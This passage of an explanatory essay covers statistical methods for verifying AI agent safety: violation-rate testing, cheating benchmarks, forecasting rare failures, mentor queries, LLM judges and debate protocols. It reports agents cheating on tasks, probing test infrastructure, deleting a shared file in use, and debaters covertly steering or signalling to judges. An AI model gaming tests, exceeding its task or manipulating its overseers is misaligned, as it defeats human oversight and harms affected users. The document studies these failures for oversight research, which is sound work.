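Testing 2,995 runs is enough only if none of them contains a violation. One violation raises the requirement to about 4,750 runs. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would complete 2,995 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, its rate would have to be about 0.0017%.

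Testing new versions until one passes invalidates the guarantee. If a developer tests 14 versions in turn and each breaks the limit in 0.1% of runs, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

The number of runs needed also depends on how many violations the evaluator misses. An evaluator who misses one in five would need about 3,750 clean runs to support the same claim, and would have to know their miss rate. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting agents that satisfy a task's checks while violating its intent. Efroni's remedy is to plant loopholes in the tasks and use a program to detect when an agent exploits them.

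### What a public test can separate

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

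According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With only one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, which isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so there were probably more runs. But its confidence interval, 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If we assume the same precision for the other models, we can estimate which differences are larger than chance would easily produce, using the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

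| Comparison | Scores | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6% and 62.8% | 8.4 |

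The test clearly separates the top of the ranking from the middle and the bottom, but not neighbouring models near the top. Reliably telling 0.8% from 1.1% would take about 16,000 independent runs of each model. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might separate a few more pairs, since they all faced the same 25 scenarios.

Even a perfect score on this test could not show that the failure rate is low. With no failures in 140 independent runs, the upper limit on that rate would be 2.1%. If an agent's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, repeat runs would add no information, and 25 clean scenarios would leave a limit of 11%. That calculation also assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the agent's future work, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them for the test.

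Rates also depend heavily on how the instructions state the limit. In Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026), OpenAI's Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs of a test meant to evaluate its own ability. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra used one in none of five runs. The definition plainly made a difference, but zero uses in five runs is consistent with a rate as high as 45%.

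*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs, one for each combination of 22 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three sets of instructions. Adding explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Even if a model never cheated on the 23 tasks, its true cheating rate could still be as high as 12% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

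### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A violation rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 violations in a million runs. To have a 95% chance of no violations in a million runs, an agent needs a rate of about one in 20 million. Showing that with clean runs alone would take 58 million runs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring its probability of eliciting forbidden content, not just whether a single response contains it. Every query has some such probability, even if it is tiny. For a particular forbidden sentence, a developer can calculate it from the model's own output probabilities, without sampling responses or using a human judge. The highest probabilities among the test queries show how close the model came to failing.

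Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx K\,n^{-\kappa}$$

when $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues estimate the two constants by fitting a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after taking logarithms twice, and extend the line to larger $n$.

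Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent in powers of ten has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, and the formula applies the same factor at each further step:

| Queries | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
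| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who collected one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, however, a larger deployment would contain queries that produce the forbidden sentence fairly often. Even without any such query, small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the sentence, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once.

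Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous kind of error, and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

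They also ran a smaller test, sampling responses and looking for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast needs stronger assumptions than a count of clean runs. Both methods assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. The forecast also assumes that the ten highest values belong to the tail that the formula describes. If one query in 50,000 triggers a failure in a quite different way, a test of 1,000 will probably miss it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and gave no margins of error for their forecasts. Developers can use such forecasts to decide where to look for failures, but would still need the 58 million runs as proof.

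### Asking a mentor when unsure

If the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation, it can also ask a person what to do before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is enough to avoid irreparable mistakes. At each of $T$ steps the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action $y$ on input $x$ has a probability $\mu_t(x,y)$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of surviving minus its own:

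$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero, which is too weak to ensure safety. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is right 99% of the time. If each mistake has a 10% chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving them all is about 0.003%.

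The agent also needs a way to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from a similar input $x'$ at a new input $x$ changes the probability of survival by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. They prove that this assumption alone isn't enough. If the share of steps on which an agent queries the mentor shrinks to zero, there are environments where its regret approaches 1, so catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

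For example, suppose the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent has two possible actions. The right action varies between sections without any pattern, and each wrong action adds a risk of up to one in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, which leaves it only about a 0.001% chance of surviving. Asking 10,000 questions, one in each section, would solve this environment, but over a longer run, an agent limited to 10,000 questions would also fail if there were enough sections.

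The guarantee holds again if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. A cutoff on the volume of an alert qualifies, provided that the inputs have some randomness and no adversary can place them exactly around the cutoff. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer, which keeps mistakes rare. At other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy chooses. If the mentor has never chosen that action for an input close to the current one, the algorithm asks before acting, which limits the harm from each mistake.

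For inputs that lie on a line, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds work out as follows:

| Steps | Share of steps with a query | Mistakes | Greatest risk per mistake | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 11% | 100 | $10^{-4}$ | 1% |
| $10^9$ | 3.3% | 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% |
| $10^{12}$ | 1.0% | 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.01% |

The share of inputs the agent asks about can shrink because it needs only a limited number of familiar inputs before every new one is close to an old one. A longer run requires these familiar inputs to be more closely spaced to keep the total risk down, so the number of queries keeps growing, from about 110,000 to about 10 billion in the table.

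With $n$-dimensional inputs, the share of queries falls as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ and the added risk as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Halving the share of queries takes 64 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4.4 trillion times as many with ten. The theorem therefore shows that self-sufficiency is possible, but its guarantee is of little help to a person supervising a robot with a camera, because images have many dimensions.

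A robot that never moves may be perfectly safe without doing its job well. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to reward. In their example, one of two actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and an agent that can't ask for help has no way to tell which is which. An agent that chose wrongly could still satisfy many older guarantees, because they compare it with a better policy only from the bad state onwards. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state and count all the reward that follows. The average loss of reward per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both still shrink to zero, even if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

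All of this requires the agent to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. In experiments that Plaut describes, an agent in the video game CoinRun had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let agents hand control to a mentor, but using any of several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar input to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random.

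Two simple rules for when to ask for help did best. Under the first, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so long, unsuccessful attempts usually ended in a request for help. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. With that rule, the robot on the weak floor could fall through before it asked for help.

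## Making costly human judgements go further

Labels, comparisons, clean test runs and requests for help all take people's time, but they involve two kinds of judgement. Some judgements define the constraint, such as deciding whether a ban on offensive language covers a history lesson that quotes it. Others apply a constraint that people have already settled, such as checking whether a reply contains offensive language outside a quotation.

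Applying a rule usually takes far more time than settling what it means. If 20 people spend five minutes each on 50 borderline cases to settle the meaning, that takes 83 hours. Checking 100,000 of a chatbot's replies against the rule, at 30 seconds each, takes 833 hours. A machine can take over much of the checking if it gives the answers people would have given, but it can't take over defining the rule in the same way, because there is no right answer for it to match until people have decided a case.

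### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

The cheapest way to check 100,000 replies is to have a language model judge them. Suppose 10% of the replies break the rule, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the acceptable ones. It then flags 13.5% of all replies, which overstates the violation rate by 3.5 percentage points. Having it label another million replies would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this overstatement.

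Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human sample to correct this kind of error. People label $n$ randomly chosen replies that the judge has also labelled, and the average difference between the two sets of labels estimates the judge's bias. Let $s$ be 1 if a person finds a violation and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict. With $N$ further replies that only the judge has labelled, the estimated violation rate is

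$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

The method requires no assumptions about the judge. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it. The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\hat\theta=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s-s)}{n}$$

In the example, the judge's verdicts have a variance of $0.135\times0.865$, or 0.117. The difference $\tilde s-s$ is 1 for the 4.5% of replies that are false alarms, −1 for the 1% that are missed violations and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $0.055-0.035^2$, or 0.054. With 1,000 human labels and 100,000 machine labels,

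$$\frac{0.117}{100{,}000}+\frac{0.054}{1{,}000}\approx0.000055$$

The 1,000 human labels alone would give a variance of $0.1\times0.9/1{,}000$, or 0.00009. A refinement in *PPI++* (2023) takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate, with the weight that minimizes variance. Here the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.65.

| Method | Standard error | Human labels that would do as well alone |
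|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels | 0.95 points | 1,000 |
| The same, with 100,000 machine labels | 0.74 points | About 1,640 |
| The same, with the best weight | 0.64 points | About 2,230 |

The saving is entirely in application. The 1,000 human labels still determine what counts as a violation.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Even unlimited machine labels can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can save more from the same kind of data. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.56.

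They also proved that the saving is at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In a safety test, this limit applies when the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model behaves acceptably. Many judges will meet that condition, because even a judge that approved every reply would agree with people as often as the model behaves acceptably. If the model behaves acceptably 99% of the time, a judge has to agree with people more than 99% of the time before a larger saving is possible.

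A short calculation shows where the half comes from. Let $v$ be the share of replies that break the rule, $u$ the share that the judge flags, $P$ the share of flags that are correct and $R$ the share of violations that the judge catches. Then

$$\rho^2=\frac{P-v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{R-u}{1-u}$$

The judge's mistakes are its false alarms plus its misses, and the violations are its catches plus its misses. So if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are violations, it has at least as many false alarms as catches. At most half its flags are then correct, so $P\le\tfrac12$. If the judge also does better than chance, the first fraction is at most a half and the second is at most 1.

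The limit matters most when violations are rare. The table uses the same judge as before, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies.

| Replies that break the rule | Judge's verdicts that are correct | Replies flagged | Most human labels it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.5% | 13.5% | 56% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 9.3% | 41% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 5.9% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 5.1% | 1.5% |

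As the chatbot gets safer, the judge remains about 95% accurate but becomes almost useless for measuring how safe the chatbot is.

A better judge raises the limit: one that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to three-quarters of the labels. A judge can be that much better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample, so a developer can save more by choosing which replies people label. At a violation rate of 1%, about 15% of flagged replies break the rule, compared with 0.1% of the others. If people use 41% of 1,000 labels on flagged replies, and the developer then weights the two groups by their true sizes, the standard error falls from 0.31 percentage points to 0.16. A random sample would need nearly 3,700 labels to match that.

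Dorner and colleagues measured how many labels judges could save on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. With yes-or-no scores, they could save more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so a stronger judge saves no more labels if that model has improved as much.

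A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still misstate a model's score by 15 points in either direction, though developers often defend a judge by citing its agreement rate. It can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those questions right plus another 5% of the set, for a true score of 85%, and model B gets them right plus another 10%, for 90%. If the developer marks both models against the judge's answers, A scores 95% and B scores 90%, because every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

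Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether the violation rate is below some limit $\alpha$. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often the judge catches violations (TPR) and how often it raises false alarms (FPR), then converts the limit on violations into a limit on flags:

$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

For the judge above, a 1% limit on replies that break the rule becomes a 5.85% limit on flagged replies. Most of those flags are false alarms, so the developer needs a very accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the developer estimates it at 5.5% instead of 5%, they would conclude from a flag rate of 5.85% that only 0.4% of replies break the rule. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,300 human labels of acceptable replies.

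The rates may also differ between kinds of reply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge is better at some cases than others, and gives a version of its correction that treats groups of cases separately.

### Experiments that cut human labels

Online platforms have used models to do most of the work of applying rules to content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that estimates every day how much of what users see breaks a platform's rules. The system draws a random sample, using existing risk scores to make some content more likely to be selected, and reweights the results to correct for this. A language model labels the sample using instructions that subject experts have reviewed, and the operators keep checking its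 labels against a trusted set. Labelling was about 15 times as fast as purely human review and cost less than a tenth as much, with decisions of similar quality. The experts now mostly define the rules and check that the model follows them.

In August 2025, Google Research (2025) announced a way to train models to recognise unsafe advertisements from far fewer labels. A summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describes the procedure:

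1. A language model labels a large pool of ads.
2. A clustering algorithm finds places where ads labelled safe and ads labelled unsafe are similar.
3. Experts label examples from those places.
4. The developers retrain the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process until its agreement with the experts stops improving.

The experiments replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55% to 65% better when trained on the expert labels than when trained on the crowdsourced ones. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well with either set, according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC.

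Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction is important here because about 95% of the ads were harmless. Two raters who each flagged a random 5% would agree on 90.5% of ads, but their kappa would be zero. A relative improvement of 60% doesn't show how good the final model was, since kappa could have risen from 0.2 to 0.32 or from 0.5 to 0.8.

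The experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of 220 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to the largest reductions in Google's production systems. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the new labels came from experts and covered the hardest cases. Asking experts about cases near the boundary, a form of active learning, concentrates their time on the judgements that define the policy. But if the first model confidently mislabels a whole category of forbidden ads as safe, those ads won't look borderline, and the experts may never see them.

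Before relying on a model's labels, a developer can test whether the model is a fair substitute for a human annotator. Older tests require the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in large datasets. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with, say, three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level.

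By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.6, its disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed panel's alpha must be above 0.56. The model passes if it meets this requirement in at least about 95% of the repeated samples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 11 of which the older tests couldn't handle. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When each model used whichever of five prompting techniques suited it best, the number rose to 95, or 47%. Success depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test, or 300 human judgements at three labels each.

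The test measures whether a model preserves what annotators agree on, so a model that ignores a small group's objections may pass. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when this matters. They also recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is little shared judgement to preserve. A sample of 100 items is too small when violations are rare. If 1% of items break the rule, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no violations.

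### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Model-made labels are easiest to check when a person can judge each case quickly. Some cases, such as a major change to a software system, are too large to judge quickly. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two models argue about such a case until their disagreement narrows to something small enough for a person to check.

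*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can settle this by checking which version the production system runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

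In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They represent the problem as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her calculation or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of $s$ gates, the judge reads at most

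$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. Reading which gate Bob has chosen takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and the other three are the gate's output and its two inputs. A circuit of $2^{40}$ gates, about 1.1 trillion, therefore needs at most 43 bits. If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake at some gate, so Bob always has something to point to.

Suppose we want to know whether any of an agent's 1,024 actions was forbidden. A circuit of 1,023 gates can combine the answers for each action in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Alice claims that every action was allowed, but action 700 was forbidden. If she writes that neither action 699 nor action 700 was forbidden, Bob points to the gate that combines them, and the judge looks at the two actions. The judge reads 13 bits in all, but only two require judging the agent's behaviour. A computer could read the other 11, which record what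 the debaters wrote.

If an answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs at least 20 queries. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and is 43 queries for a circuit with a trillion gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is closer to a minimum than to a number that is always enough.

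### When nobody can find the flaw

The logarithmic count assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake. Real models may be able to detect that an argument is wrong but not locate the mistake. Alice could split a false claim into 1,000 difficult subclaims, one of which is false, even if she can't identify the false one. If Bob has to guess, he has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in experiments.

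In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Alice still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim next. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice can't show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so Bob wins. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

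This protection makes some true arguments fail. Suppose a safety claim depends on 100 subclaims that are all true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If the subclaims are independent, Bob's estimates imply only a 37% chance that all of them are true, yet no single estimate is far enough off for Alice to dispute. The protocol therefore works only if Alice can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. Otherwise it rejects her claim even if it is true. For a constraint, this means blocking some acceptable behaviour, which is usually the safer mistake. The 2026 version also corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

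The guarantee for Bob holds only on average over questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 statements are false. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by checking a single statement at random. If Alice says instead that 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol avoids this by letting Bob win outright if he can show that her argument is too sensitive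 to individual mistakes.

Let $\rho$ now measure this sensitivity, so that Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of choosing a false subclaim. In the example, $\rho$ is about 4. If Alice must support each subclaim with further subclaims, for $d$ levels in total, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three levels and $\rho = 4$, this bound is 1 in 64, so 191 debates have at least a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. A person judges one final subclaim per debate, so this takes 191 judgements, while checking every final subclaim would take $99^3$, or 970,299.

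Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. In this example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 answers, including any that Bob consults, when all the final questions are different. But if Bob can reliably predict what people would say, he can check the subclaims himself and bring a person only the one he believes to be false.

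### Debates with weaker judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate in two studies from 2022. A 2023 study had more success with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger test on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and language models, most of them weaker, stood in for human judges. In every task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser that was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

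Judges that answered without help were a harder baseline for debate to beat. Debate beat it when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all. When a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. Judges were much better at rejecting a wrong answer when they heard a debate instead.

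These models are long out of date, and they were not rewarded for winning debates during training, although the theory assumes that debaters are. Stronger debaters did make the judges more accurate, which is a hopeful sign. Li and colleagues point to a more recent success with a similar method in mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and there is often no such agreement about acceptable behaviour. It is still unknown whether debates between real models need only a logarithmic number of queries.

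### The person at the end of the debate

The theory of debate usually treats human judgement as an oracle that always gives the correct answer to any question simple enough to ask. Real people make mistakes, and more debates give them more chances to do so. Suppose Alice is honest, but the person judging wrongly rejects 5% of true subclaims. Over 191 debates, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is 99.99%, so a rule that rejects a claim after a single failure would reject almost every true claim. Taking the majority of seven independent answers in each debate reduces this chance to about 4%, but raises the number of judgements from 191 to 1,337. Extra answers don't help if everyone is wrong because they all miss the same fact.

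An older protocol, from 2024, allows for answers that vary by assuming that each question has some probability of receiving a yes. This could also describe a population whose members disagree. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the protocol's rules. Alice states the probability at each step, and if Bob disputes one, the judge collects enough answers to check it. For a problem with a sensitivity constant of 1, Alice's figure can be off by at most about one part in 600, and settling one dispute takes about 20 million answers under the paper's formula, or about 166,000 hours at 30 seconds each. A less conservative formula might give a far smaller number, but measuring a probability this precisely from yes-or-no answers always takes many of them. Even an exact percentage wouldn't show why people's answers differ or whose answer should count.

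Holland and colleagues also show that a correct verdict doesn't prevent a debater from influencing the judge in other ways. A debater can usually choose between several honest arguments that would win. In the 2024 protocol, it can also shade its probabilities slightly without losing, and the direction of the shading can convey information about an unrelated question. Each round conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They address this by looking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits the shading but gives the judge more work.

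For a constraint, the debaters' choice of arguments could matter more than the hidden information. Someone who judges hundreds of disputes about privacy will form a view of what privacy requires, partly from the facts and comparisons the debaters chose to mention. The debaters could gradually change how that person would define the limit in new cases, even if every verdict were correct.

Sometimes the person whose limit is being learned hasn't yet decided where it lies. Suppose two models debate whether a cleaning robot broke its owner's rule against entering private rooms when it went into a bedroom whose door was ajar. They soon narrow the dispute to whether an open door counts as permission. If the owner has never thought about this, neither model is wrong, and the owner has to decide before anyone can apply the rule to this case. The debate has saved the owner from reading the robot's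 whole record, but the theorems assume that the last question already has an answer.
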